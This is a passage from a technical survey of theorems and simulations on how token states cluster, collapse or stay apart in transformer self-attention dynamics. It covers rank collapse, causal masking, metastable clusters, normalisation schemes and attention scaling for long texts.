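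When V is the identity and the attention weights are positive, a token always moves towards the tokens it attends to, which makes clustering almost inevitable. *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers* (Li, Maranzatto et al., 2026) studies the effect of other matrices on tokens that move on a circle. To make the problem solvable, it uses *linear attention*, which replaces the exponential of the score with the score itself. A negative score then makes the head subtract a token's value instead of adding it.

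For identity matrices, the pull between two tokens becomes cos φ sin φ = ½ sin 2φ. In terms of the doubled angles 2θᵢ, this is exactly the Kuramoto model with equal frequencies, and the weights now depend on content. But doubling sends opposite points of the circle to the same angle, so when the doubled angles synchronize, the tokens themselves usually gather at two opposite points.

Li and colleagues proved that a similar reduction works for any Q, K and V when tokens have two coordinates. Each token responds to the others only through one complex number, the average of exp(2iθⱼ). With infinitely many tokens that start from a suitable distribution, this average follows its own equation, so it can be computed without tracking individual tokens. Their main results hold for almost every starting value of the average. In the table, (a, b; −b, a) denotes the matrix with rows (a, b) and (−b, a),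 with a and b positive.

| QK matrix | Value matrix | Condition | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| any non-zero | identity | positive trace, or determinant at most 0 | two fixed clusters |
| any | identity | symmetric part negative definite | no clusters |
| identity | symmetric | largest eigenvalue at least 0 | two fixed clusters |
| identity | symmetric | largest eigenvalue below 0 | no clusters |
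| identity | (a, b; −b, a) | none | two clusters that rotate forever |
| identity | (a, b; −b, −a) | a at least b | two fixed clusters |
| identity | (a, b; −b, −a) | a below b | endless oscillation without clusters |

When the QK matrix is the identity, the eigenvalues of V explain the pattern. For V = (a, b; −b, a), they are a ± ib, where the positive real part gathers the tokens and the imaginary part rotates them. For V = (a, b; −b, −a), they are ±√(a² − b²), which are real when a exceeds b and imaginary when b exceeds a. Near a = b, a tiny change in the weights can switch the system from clustering to oscillation. Li and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may matter when engineers store a model's weights at lower precision.

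They also simulated 200 tokens with 100 coordinates each, using both linear attention and the exponential weights of USA. The linear model behaved as it does on the circle. With exponential weights, the tokens usually gathered at one point instead of two, which makes sense because these weights are never negative. When V was the identity, they did so for every type of QK matrix tested, including those that prevent clustering in the linear model. The rotating clusters and oscillations also appeared with exponential weights. At a = b, clustering in the linear model took until about t = 150,000, thousands of times longer than when a was larger, so a real transformer has far too few layers to reach some of these long-run states.

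These results suggest that attention does not inherently pull tokens together. For heads with positive weights, whether it does depends largely on the value matrix. The particle view could also pass the test of prediction, because someone can compute the eigenvalues of a trained value matrix and predict which behaviour to expect before looking at the token states.

A direct comparison would be easiest in looped transformers, which actually keep their weights fixed because they apply the same block many times. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which the output of such a block settled into a cycle, but they call the resemblance to their rotating clusters only qualitative.

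### From two coordinates to thousands

Rigollet writes that the two-dimensional case is "not of direct practical relevance to Transformers" but useful for intuition and as a source of analytical tools. That seems right, although the energy argument and the two-token equation both hold on a sphere of any dimension. The two-token equation does so because, with identity weights, two tokens stay in the plane they span.

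Geshkovski and colleagues also show that if n tokens start at right angles to one another, then at any later time the angle between tokens is the same for every pair, and it follows a single equation. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the equation should approximately describe random tokens as well. They prove that it does with probability at least 1 − 2n²/d^(1/64), where d is the number of coordinates. Even for two tokens, this bound is above zero only if d exceeds 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, so it guarantees nothing for any real model. The bound is probably very pessimistic, since in their simulations with 32 tokens the approximation improved visibly as d grew.

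The circle also misrepresents distances between tokens in high dimensions. With twenty tokens on a circle, neighbours are on average 18° apart, so at high β they are close enough to pull each other strongly. Random vectors with 1,024 coordinates are usually within 4° of a right angle to one another, so none has a close neighbour. Trained models match neither case, since the order parameter of 0.81 at the start of GPT-2 implies an average cosine of a little over 0.6 between tokens, or an angle of roughly 50°.

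A more serious problem for interpretability is that two coordinates leave little room for a head to match on one feature and copy another. In "keep … in mind", the state of "in" has to move towards something that helps predict "mind", which may not be the state of "keep". With identity weights, it could only move towards the state of "keep". Nunley (2026) similarly argues in *Attention as Frustrated Synchronization* that agreement with a retrieved context shows where that context is but not what came after it, so it suits retrieval but not prediction.

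To apply the circle equations to a trained head, a researcher would have to find a plane in the space of token states that the QK and OV matrices both map into itself, then show that the token differences that matter for the output lie mostly in that plane. In their simulations of rotation and oscillation, Li and colleagues ensured that such planes existed by building the value matrix from two-by-two blocks, but there is no obvious reason why training would produce them.

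## Theorems on tokens collapsing into clusters

With identity weights, attention pulls tokens towards one another. Whether they all end up at a single point depends on which parts of a transformer the equations include. Attention on its own can make all token states nearly identical within a few layers. With a residual path, normalisation and a causal mask, the collapse is slower and can end in two clusters, whose positions depend mainly on the value matrix.

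### Attention without a residual path

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, removed the residual path and the feed-forward blocks, so that each layer replaces the token states with its attention output. Let r be the spread of the tokens, meaning their distance from the nearest arrangement in which all states are identical. With one head per layer, the spread after L layers satisfies

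r_L ≤ k^((3^L − 1)/2) · r₀^(3^L)

where k depends on the size of the weights. If k = 1 and the spread starts at 0.1, it is at most 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. This decay is *doubly exponential*, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The limit is rank collapse, since a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

The cube comes from the softmax. Each token state can be written as a common vector plus a small difference of size r. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change its attention weights, so only two terms in the scores matter. One is the same for every attending token, and the other is a product of two differences, so the attention weights of any two tokens differ by only about r². Each token uses its weights to average differences of size r, so the results differ by about r³.

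The bound guarantees collapse only if k·r₀² is below 1, so the tokens must start out similar or the weights must be small. With H heads, k is H times larger. Dong and colleagues call the condition on the weights pessimistic, because in their experiments tokens collapsed even when the weights were much larger than it allows.

Restoring the feed-forward blocks multiplies k by the largest factor by which a block can stretch the distance between two states. This slows the collapse but does not rule it out. The residual path has a stronger effect because it lets information skip any layer, and the route that skips every layer delivers the original states unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that, with a residual path, there are infinitely many choices of weights for which the spread never shrinks at any depth. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention adds nothing. The proof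 does not show that trained networks avoid collapse.

Dong and colleagues also measured the spread of tokens in three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. Without the residual path, the tokens collapsed rapidly in all three, both before and after training. This shows that the models need the residual path, but it is weak evidence about what attention does when the path is there. Deleting the path from a trained model also gives its later layers inputs unlike any in training, a problem Dong and colleagues warn about for the feed-forward blocks.

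### Fixed weights without normalisation

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, kept the residual path and treated depth as continuous time:

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

The model has one head, the same weights at every depth, and no feed-forward block, mask or normalisation. The outcome depends on the *spectrum* of V, its set of eigenvalues. An eigenvector of V is a direction that V only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which V scales it.

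In the simplest case, each token has one coordinate, so its state is a single number, as are Q, K and V. If V and QK are positive, the matrix of attention weights converges to a matrix whose entries are nearly all 0 or 1. For almost every starting position, each token ends up attending only to the leftmost or the rightmost token. Geshkovski and colleagues call the tokens that receive this attention *leaders*. The limiting matrix has rank 1 or 2, however long the text.

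This happens because the score between two tokens is proportional to xᵢxⱼ, so a token to the right of zero scores highest with the rightmost token, and a token to the left of zero with the leftmost. The states grow exponentially with depth, so the gaps between scores do too. The softmax exponentiates those gaps, which makes the other weights shrink to zero at a doubly exponential rate.

Geshkovski and colleagues present this result as mathematical confirmation that leaders appear in real transformers, and suggest that leaders typically carry the most information. The theorem supports neither claim very well, because a leader is a token at the edge of the group, regardless of what the token means, and the proof covers only one coordinate. The evidence for leaders in higher dimensions comes from simulations.

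For more coordinates, the researchers remove the exponential growth by studying the rescaled states zᵢ = e^(−tV)xᵢ. Their results form a small catalogue:

| Value matrix | Condition on queries and keys | Where the tokens end up |
|---|---|---|
| identity | QᵀK positive definite | corners of a convex polytope (rescaled states) |
| one leading eigenvalue, positive | positive score of the leading eigenvector with itself | at most three parallel hyperplanes (rescaled states) |
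| repeated positive leading eigenvalue, plus a technical condition on V | QᵀK positive definite | corners of a polytope in some directions, a subspace in the others (rescaled states) |
| minus the identity | QᵀK is the identity | the origin (original states) |

When V is the identity, the rescaled states follow zᵢ′ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(zⱼ − zᵢ). Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, so the smallest convex shape containing them can only shrink. This shape converges to a polytope, and for almost all starting positions the tokens converge to its corners.

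The tokens do not all meet at one corner, because the original states keep growing and the attention scores grow with them. This has the same effect as increasing β exponentially, until tokens at different corners almost stop attending to each other.

The result in the second row of the table assumes much less about V, and its conclusion is weaker. A hyperplane fixes only one coordinate, so in a model with 1,024 coordinates, two tokens on the same hyperplane can still differ in the other 1,023. "Cluster" here means that tokens agree in one direction, and they can still carry almost any amount of information in the others.

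### A single point on the sphere

Normalisation stops the scores from growing and changes where the tokens end up. Geshkovski and colleagues recall in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* that all tokens converge to one point at any β, from almost every starting configuration, when they lie on a sphere, they have at least three coordinates and the weights are identity matrices. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, summarise the proof in three steps.

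1. Attention moves the tokens uphill on an energy, which is a smooth enough function to force them to converge to some stationary arrangement.
2. From almost every start, they avoid arrangements that are saddles, which have at least one direction leading further uphill.
3. Every stationary arrangement is a saddle, except those with all tokens at one point.

The third step needs an uphill direction for every other arrangement. One can look for it by pushing all tokens the same way, say along the first coordinate axis, and computing how the energy curves. Any single push may fail. But in the sum over all d axes, a pair of tokens whose states have cosine c contributes a positive multiple of

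(1 − c)(d − 2 − c)

plus a term that is never negative. With d = 3 this product is (1 − c)², which is positive unless the two tokens coincide. At least one of the pushes must therefore lead uphill. With d = 2 the product is −c(1 − c), which is negative for any two tokens less than 90° apart, so the circle needs a different proof.

"Almost every start" excludes starting positions where the pulls on a token balance exactly. Chen and colleagues describe one token at the top of a circle and two heavier groups placed symmetrically around the bottom. The groups merge, but the top token stays where it is because they pull it equally to the left and right, a balance that the slightest asymmetry would break.

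The proof does not establish how fast the tokens converge. If all tokens start in a common hemisphere, however, they converge exponentially fast. This condition always holds for n vectors in general position when n ≤ d, where d is the number of coordinates. For Pythia-410M, this would cover any text of up to 1,024 tokens. The speed depends on the starting positions and decreases as the number of tokens grows.

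The residual path is why the collapse is exponential here but doubly exponential in the stack without one. Suppose the tokens are already close, with states x + rᵢ. Attention then outputs roughly x for every token. Adding this to each token's state through the residual path gives about 2x + rᵢ, and rescaling to length 1 leaves x + rᵢ/2. The differences therefore halve at each layer instead of being cubed, as they are without the residual path.

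Chen and colleagues replaced the tokens with a continuous distribution on the sphere, called the *mean-field* limit, to get convergence rates that do not depend on the number of tokens. They proved that if the distribution starts within a small enough cap, it contracts exponentially to a point. Their condition allows a cap with an angular radius of 2.9° at β = 1 and 1.5° at β = 8, while the average angle between tokens at the start of GPT-2 is roughly 50°. They also proved exponential convergence from much more general distributions if the average state is not zero and β is below a threshold that depends on the distribution.

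Some limit of this kind on β is necessary. In their counterexample, a third of the tokens start near one point of a circle and two thirds near the opposite point, with each group spread symmetrically. At β = 100, tokens respond almost only to their own group, and each group contracts to its own point. At small β, the larger group would pull the smaller one apart. The example depends on symmetry. If the two groups were not exactly opposite, they would probably merge eventually, but very slowly, because the pull between them would be about e²⁰⁰ times weaker than the pull within each. Rigollet accordingly describes the single cluster as what remains after long-lived arrangements of several clusters.

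### Causal masking makes the first token decisive

With a causal mask, tokens no longer move uphill on a shared energy, because later tokens don't influence earlier ones. But the mask also makes the problem easier, because the tokens can be analyzed in order. The first token attends only to itself, so its equation is x₁′ = P_x₁[Vx₁]. If V is the identity, the right-hand side is zero and the first token never moves.

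Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved that in this case all later tokens converge to the first token's starting position, for almost all starting positions. Only the first token pulls on the second, which converges to it unless the two start exactly opposite each other. The third is pulled toward the first token and toward the second, which is itself approaching the first, and so on for later tokens. The result holds for any Q, K and β, because the attention weights only need to be positive and vary smoothly. These parameters affect how fast a token moves but not where it ends up.

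This generality makes the theorem less useful for interpretability. In the limit it describes, every token has become a copy of the first, so it no longer matters which tokens the QK matrix selects.

*Consensus is all you get* (Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada, 2025) concludes that tokens converge to a single point even if the weights change with depth, according to the summary in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026). The result requires a symmetric V and tokens that all start in one hemisphere. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the method, *input-to-state stability*. Each token would settle if the earlier tokens stood still, and small movements in the earlier tokens disturb it only slightly. So once the first token settles, the second must settle, then the third, and so on.

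*Deep learning from a control vantage point* concludes that all results to date suggest tokens collapse to one point, although no fully general analysis exists. Masked attention with more general value matrices does not fit that conclusion well.

### Two clusters

If V has a single largest eigenvalue, with unit eigenvector ξ, the first token converges to either ξ or −ξ. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that if all eigenvalues of V are positive and distinct, every token converges to ξ or −ξ, again for any Q and K. If several eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, they expect the tokens to form a single cluster at one of those eigenvectors instead.

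Two tokens are enough to see how a second cluster can survive. Let the first token sit at ξ, let QᵀK be the identity, and let all other eigenvalues of V equal λ₂. If c is the cosine between the second token and ξ, then c changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − c²) · [λ₁ exp(βc) + (λ₁ − λ₂) exp(β) c]

The first term in the brackets is the pull of the first token. The second comes from the token's attention to itself, which moves it towards whichever of ξ and −ξ is nearer. When V is the identity, λ₁ = λ₂ and the second term vanishes, so the token always joins the first token.

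With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5 and β = 1, the bracket changes sign at c = −0.46, an angle of 118°. A token that starts within 118° of ξ ends up at ξ, and one that starts further away ends up at −ξ. On a circle, about 35% of starting directions lead to −ξ. In 1,024 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to ξ, so almost every random token would end up at ξ. At β = 8, the boundary moves to almost exactly 90°, and random tokens would split about evenly between ξ and −ξ. The theorem therefore allows one cluster or two, depending on β and the gap between the eigenvalues.

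The example also shows that "one hemisphere" in *Consensus is all you get* must mean that all tokens start on the same side of the sphere as measured along ξ. Two tokens 120° apart share a hemisphere, yet at β = 1 they can end up at opposite points.

Nguyen and colleagues partly proved the conjecture and extended it to weights that vary with depth. Their two-stage argument follows the last token after all earlier ones have settled at ξ or −ξ.

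The first step is to reduce the number of dimensions. Suppose the last token has components along two eigenvectors other than ξ, with eigenvalues λᵢ and λⱼ. Apart from small errors from earlier tokens, the ratio of the first component to the second grows at the relative rate a(λᵢ − λⱼ), where a is the token's attention to itself. The component with the larger eigenvalue therefore comes to dominate the other. If the errors shrink fast enough, at most one direction besides ξ remains significant, so the token ends up moving in a plane.

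In that plane, the token behaves like a ball on a hill whose top is the boundary between the starts that lead to ξ and those that lead to −ξ, such as the angle of 118° in the example. The ball rolls off to one side unless it starts exactly at the top. When the weights vary with depth, the hilltop moves, and if it moves back and forth quickly enough, it can keep the ball from rolling off either side. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assume that the weights settle down as depth grows, but nothing ensures this in a language model with 24 different layers.

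Unlike the conjecture, the proof also requires V to be symmetric with fixed eigenvectors and the QK matrix to have a special form that keeps ξ separate from all other directions.

The theorem is weaker than the abstract suggests. It shows that if all earlier tokens have converged, the last token repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to ξ or −ξ, except possibly on some exceptional paths. It does not show that the token stays there, which is required to extend the argument to the next token. If both points attract nearby tokens, a single close approach should be enough to keep the token there, but the theorem does not include that step.

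The paper also gives a counterexample for negative λ₁, with λ₁ = −1, λ₂ = −1.8 and β = 2 in the two-token equation. The first token now repels the second, while the second token's attention to itself still draws it towards the line through ξ and −ξ. If the second token starts within 71° of ξ, it settles 43° away from ξ, where the two effects balance. The conjecture assumes positive eigenvalues, so this does not refute it. Karagodin and colleagues had predicted that negative leading eigenvalues would produce loose clouds around ξ and −ξ rather than points.

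### Symmetric weights, separate layers and word order

The results on the sphere so far use continuous time. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, instead analysed separate layers without a mask:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + ηV Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ, rescaled to length 1

Here η is a step size and V is symmetric with a single largest eigenvalue λ₁, which is positive. An arrangement with all tokens at one eigenvector is stable if that eigenvector is the leading one and unstable otherwise.

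The reason is that once every token has the same state x, every weighted average also equals x, so the QK matrix has no effect. Each layer then multiplies x by I + ηV and rescales it, which is the *power method*, a standard way of computing an eigenvector. It finds the eigenvector for the most positive eigenvalue of V, rather than the largest in absolute value, because that eigenvalue makes 1 + ηλ largest. Altafini requires steps small enough that η|λ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue, because a large negative eigenvalue combined with a large step could make the state flip back and forth.

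The same calculation gives the speed of collapse. Near the common point, each layer divides the differences between tokens by 1 + ηλ₁. Over 24 layers, ηλ₁ = 1 would shrink them by a factor of 17 million, ηλ₁ = 0.1 by a factor of 10, and ηλ₁ = 0.01 by only 21%. Whether the limit matters in a real model therefore depends on how much each layer adds relative to the length of the state.

Altafini found that two opposite clusters can also be stable, but this is rare, and tokens converge to this arrangement only if they start very close to it. It is never stable when all attention weights are equal.

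This analysis changes little with several heads. When the states are equal, each head returns its OV matrix times the common state, so the heads' OV matrices add up. The leading eigenvector of that sum replaces ξ.

For infinitely many tokens, Chen and colleagues studied an energy in the case where V equals the QK matrix and both are symmetric. They proved that every local maximum of this energy places all tokens at one leading eigenvector, but only if the three largest eigenvalues are equal and no other is larger in absolute value. Training would hardly ever produce three exactly equal eigenvalues.

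Most of these theorems ignore word order, but *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) addresses it. The masked theorem with identity V probably still holds when scores depend on the distance between tokens, since the weights remain positive and smooth. Proofs that use an energy are more likely to fail, because they need the pulls between tokens to match the slope of a single function.

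### Evidence from models and simulations

To support their theorem, Nguyen and colleagues present two simulations and a table of fine-tuning results. In the first simulation, tokens with up to 128 coordinates passed through 200 layers built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and they approached two opposite points. This checks the mathematics but cannot show that trained weights satisfy the assumptions.

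The second simulation uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, as in the Llama 3 models. However, it does not test Llama 3. Its weights are random rather than trained to predict text, each token has two coordinates and so only one angle that can vary, and the same block runs 5,000 times, which is more layers than any language model has.

The fine-tuning results come from the 2022 paper that introduced LoRA, a method for adapting a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. Researchers adapted different matrices of GPT-3 while keeping the number of trained parameters constant:

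| Matrices adapted | WikiSQL accuracy (±0.5) | MultiNLI accuracy (±0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 70.4% | 91.0% |
| K | 70.0% | 90.8% |
| V | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| Q and K | 71.4% | 91.3% |
| Q and V | 73.7% | 91.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that V matters because its leading eigenvector attracts tokens. Adapting V helps on WikiSQL, but on MultiNLI it does no better than adapting Q, and adapting Q with V does no better than adapting Q with K. Even a consistent advantage would be weak evidence for clustering, because V determines what each head writes into the residual stream and so should matter under almost any account of attention. Nobody measured an eigenvector or a token state for this comparison.

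Altafini's test is more relevant to the question because it uses trained weights from ALBERT, which shares them across layers as the theorem assumes. When Altafini ran the attention weights in the simplified system, without feed-forward blocks, the tokens converged to the leading eigenvector of the summed OV matrices. The predicted limit can therefore appear even when the trained matrices do not meet every assumption exactly. It is still unknown whether tokens in the complete model move in the same direction, since the feed-forward blocks could change their direction.

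### What each theorem lets researchers check

Each theorem supplies at least one quantity that researchers can compute in a trained model and follow from layer to layer.

| Setting | Quantity | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only (Dong and colleagues) | spread of the token states | vanishes without the residual path |
| No normalisation, one coordinate (Geshkovski and colleagues) | number of tokens that receive nearly all attention | falls to one or two |
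| No normalisation, one leading eigenvalue (Geshkovski and colleagues) | rescaled component that separates the parallel hyperplanes | takes at most three values |
| Sphere, identity weights (Chen and colleagues) | cosines between tokens | all approach 1 |
| Causal mask, identity V (Karagodin and colleagues) | cosine of each token with the first token's initial state | approaches 1 |
| Causal mask, one positive leading eigenvalue (Nguyen and colleagues) | cosine of each token with ξ | repeatedly comes close to 1 or −1 |
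| Separate layers, symmetric V (Altafini) | cosine with the leading eigenvector, and ηλ₁ | differences shrink by 1 + ηλ₁ per layer near the common point |

Rising cosines between tokens would be consistent with several of these theorems, but the feed-forward blocks could also cause them. The tokens' cosine with ξ is a more specific test. A researcher can compute ξ from the weights alone, then check whether the tokens turn towards it more than towards other eigenvectors of the same matrix. If they do not, the two-cluster theorem does not describe that layer.

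## Long-lived groups of tokens, and how training changes the picture

A theorem about infinite depth barely constrains how tokens are arranged at layer 24, so the speed at which they approach the limit matters. When two tokens are 90° apart, the two-token equation gives a closing speed of 2/(exp β + 1) radians per unit of time, which is about 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.00025 at β = 9. If each layer is one unit of time, two tokens that start 90° apart at β = 9 are still 88° apart after 100 layers and need about 465 layers to come within 10°.

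For most of that time the tokens look settled, although they are still moving. With more tokens, whole groups can behave this way. A *metastable state* is an arrangement of several clusters that lasts for a very long time before the clusters merge further.

### How long the groups last

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that such states exist when Q, K and V are identity matrices. They assume that the tokens start in several small caps on the sphere, and that the caps are far apart compared with their size. By a time T₁, the tokens within each cap have almost merged. Until a much later time T₂, no token has strayed far from its cap, and

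T₂ ≥ (ε/n) · exp((1 − α)β)

where n is the number of tokens, ε sets the size of the caps, and α is the largest cosine between positions in different caps, after slightly enlarging the caps.

The exponential comes from the softmax. If two tokens have cosine similarity c, the attention weight from one to the other is exp(−β(1 − c)) times the weight from that token to itself. The pull between distant groups therefore fades exponentially as β grows, while the pull within a tight group does not.

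In a simulation with five tokens on a circle at β = 4, two groups formed by about t = 9 and lasted until about t = 356. If each layer counts as one unit of time, a 24-layer model would end at t = 24, when there are still two groups. The single cluster that forms at infinite depth would therefore describe its output poorly.

The proof requires much larger values of β than the simulation. For 100 tokens in two groups at right angles, with ε = 0.01 (so each cap has a radius of about 8°), the theorem applies only if β exceeds 27. At β = 28, it guarantees the groups last for at least 2,600 units of time, but its upper bound on T₁ is above 1,800, so it does not guarantee that the groups tighten within the depth of any real model. Geshkovski and colleagues believe a better proof could lower the bound on T₁.

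The theorem also allows each token to have its own cap. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so at large β a "metastable arrangement" of random tokens may just be tokens that attention has not yet moved.

### Merging one pair at a time

The groups linger because an arrangement of several tight clusters lies close to a saddle of the particle model's energy, where the slope is exponentially small in β. The tokens stay near the saddle until two clusters come close enough to merge, then move quickly to the next saddle. A plot of energy against time looks like a staircase, with a jump at each merger.

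The closest pair usually merges first. At β = 9, a token 60° away from another pulls on it about 78 times as strongly as one 90° away. As β goes to infinity, with time rescaled to match, only the closest pair moves. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, proved this in any dimension, but only until just before the first merger. Geshkovski and colleagues followed the full sequence of mergers on a circle, for specially prepared starting positions and with a modified rule that fuses nearby tokens into one heavier token.

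In the multiscale analysis, this merging is the last of three phases. The analysis assumes a very large number of tokens and a β that grows slowly with that number.

| Phase | Time it takes | What happens | What the analysis establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | does not grow with β | tokens move towards a subspace set by the weights | convergence, for invertible Q, K and V |
| Heat | proportional to β | tokens gather into clusters, or spread out if V has the opposite sign | agreement with a heat equation while its solution stays smooth, for weights that act like multiples of the identity on the subspace |
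| Pairing | exponential in β | clusters merge, closest pair first | convergence until just before the first merger |

During alignment, each token attends mostly to tokens in the direction KᵀQx. If tokens fill the sphere densely, some token always lies in that direction, and attention returns approximately a rescaled VKᵀQx. The other tokens then hardly matter, and each token moves towards the eigenspace of VKᵀQ whose eigenvalue has the largest real part. The two-cluster theorem for masked attention instead uses the leading eigenvector of V alone, so a researcher testing the theory on trained weights has two candidate directions. The alignment result is the less plausible guide for a language model, because no text contains enough tokens to fill a sphere in 1,024 dimensions.

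In the heat phase, a token averages over neighbours within a distance of about 1/√β. If more of them lie on one side, the average shifts to that side, so the token moves towards denser regions at a speed proportional to 1/β. This is diffusion run backwards, and it narrows every bump in the distribution until it becomes a cluster. In a simulation with 10,000 tokens on an ordinary sphere, clusters formed where the equation predicted. Backward diffusion also amplifies tiny irregularities, which makes the proof harder.

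Weights that change with depth might also delay merging. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their picture of a ball on a moving hill explains metastable token structures, but they support this only with a model that represents the token as a single number.

### One angle for every pair

Tokens that start at equal angles to one another keep equal angles, so the cosine ρ between any two of them describes the whole system. Rigollet gives the equation for this *equiangular model*:

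ρ′ = 2 exp(βρ)(1 − ρ)((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (exp β + (n − 1) exp(βρ))

Setting n = 2 and ρ = 0 gives the two-token speed at 90°. The denominator is the sum of a token's attention weight on itself, exp β, and its combined weight on the other tokens. When exp β is much larger than the combined weight, attention barely moves the tokens. Close to collapse, the equation simplifies to ρ′ ≈ 2(1 − ρ), so the remaining difference 1 − ρ shrinks like exp(−2t) for any β and any number of tokens.

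That exponential rate is for models in which each layer rescales the residual stream itself, a scheme called Post-LN. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* uses the equiangular model to compare Post-LN with five other schemes. The table gives the initial speed for 100 tokens at right angles to each other, with β = 1 and states of length 1. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Scheme | What it normalises | Initial speed | 1 − ρ at large depth t |
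|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | the residual stream after each block | 0.02 | exp(−2t) |
| Pre-LN | the copy that enters a block | 0.02 | 1/t² |
| Mix-LN | as Post-LN in early layers, as Pre-LN in later ones | 0.02 | 1/t² |
| Peri-LN | the copy that enters a block, and the block's output | 0.19 | 1/t² |
| nGPT, with its learned step size fixed at 1 | the block's output and the residual stream | 0.19 | exp(−2t) |
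| sqrt-scaling | as Post-LN, with the output divided by √(t + 1) | 0.02 | exp(−4√t) |

Under Pre-LN, once the tokens are aligned, every layer adds a vector in roughly the same direction, so the states grow in proportion to depth t and change direction more and more slowly. Between depths 24 and 48, the remaining difference between tokens falls by only a factor of four.

*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* treats slow collapse as better use of depth. This is debatable because the late layers preserve differences between tokens by changing the tokens' directions less. The paper itself connects Pre-LN with the "curse of depth", in which the deep layers of a language model barely change the token states.

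The paper favours Peri-LN, which moves tokens quickly in early layers and slowly in late ones, and which Google's Gemma 3 models reportedly use. It also suggests starting training with smaller Q and K matrices in the early layers, since a large β slows the first steps. The evidence for both recommendations is limited, because the authors trained no model. In their simulated transformers with random weights, 512 dimensions and one head, tokens moved faster at first under Peri-LN and nGPT, and collapsed faster later under Post-LN and nGPT, as the theory predicts. But the theory omits feed-forward blocks, and it predicts lengths grow in proportion to t under Pre-LN, whereas other researchers found growth closer to √t in networks with random weights.

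### How sharply to attend in a long text

The same denominator affects how models should handle long texts. A token's weight on itself matches its total weight on the others when exp(β(1 − ρ)) is about n. If β stays fixed while the text gets longer, the total weight on the others eventually exceeds the token's weight on itself, and attention approaches a plain average over all tokens.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets β = γ log n and finds an abrupt change at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below this threshold, attention is nearly uniform and pulls the tokens together. Above it, each token attends almost only to itself, so attention transfers almost nothing between tokens.

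For ρ = 0.6, roughly the average cosine at the start of GPT-2, the threshold is γ = 2.5, which means β ≈ 17 for 1,000 tokens and β ≈ 29 for 100,000. Suppose the residual stream and the attention output have equal weight. In the limit of many tokens, one layer then raises the cosine from 0.6 to 0.86 if γ is below the threshold and to 0.73 if γ equals it. If γ is above the threshold, the cosine stays at 0.6. Below the same threshold, almost no gradient passes through the attention block, which would also make the block hard to train.

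The change is this abrupt because all competitors have the same score. When Chen and colleagues let the angles vary, they found a range of γ in which each token attends to a small group of relevant tokens, which is what a useful head should do.

Engineers were already multiplying attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text, n. Qwen's models and the methods SSMax and SWAN-GPT use log n, while YaRN uses (log n)². *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, cites the theory as establishing that log n scaling is necessary to keep attention sharp, but later work does not support such a general rule.

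Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, tested other powers of log n. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, and it predicted the text best at powers between 2 and 2.5. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model that learned a separate β for every position, and the learned values fitted a power of 0.4 to 0.5. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a separate scale for each head, in which a plain log n curve fitted far worse than a constant would have. Even the best curve, with an adjustable power for each head, explained only 17% of the variation.

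Hayase and Karakida attribute the disagreement to the gaps between attention scores. For one row of scores, let N(t) be the number of tokens, including the top one, that score within t of the top score. The critical inverse temperature is the largest value of log N(t)/t. If 4 tokens lie within 1 of the top score and 1,000 lie within 4, the ratios are 1.39 and 1.73, so the critical value is at least 1.73. Attention cannot separate the leading tokens when the inverse temperature is well below the critical value, and the top token gets nearly all the attention weight when it is well above. In the equiangular model, every competitor has the same gap, so the critical value scales as log n.

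How the critical scale grows with n depends on how the keys are arranged. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws keys at random from a sphere in d dimensions and finds a critical scale of n^(2/(d−1)). With d = 64, this scale grows by 16% between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, while log n grows by 67%. With d = 3, the critical scale grows a hundredfold. The formula describes very long texts in a fixed dimension, so it may be inaccurate at these lengths when d = 64.

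Engineers would do better to measure the score gaps than to assume that one law fits all models. The measurement works for a single head and a single query, so it also meets the test of location. It is less useful for interpretability, because the attention weights already show whether a head is averaging or selecting.

### What training changes

All of these results take the weights as given. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) studies what happens when some of the weights are trained. In its model, tokens cluster early, stay clustered through most of the layers, and can leave the cluster near the last layers.

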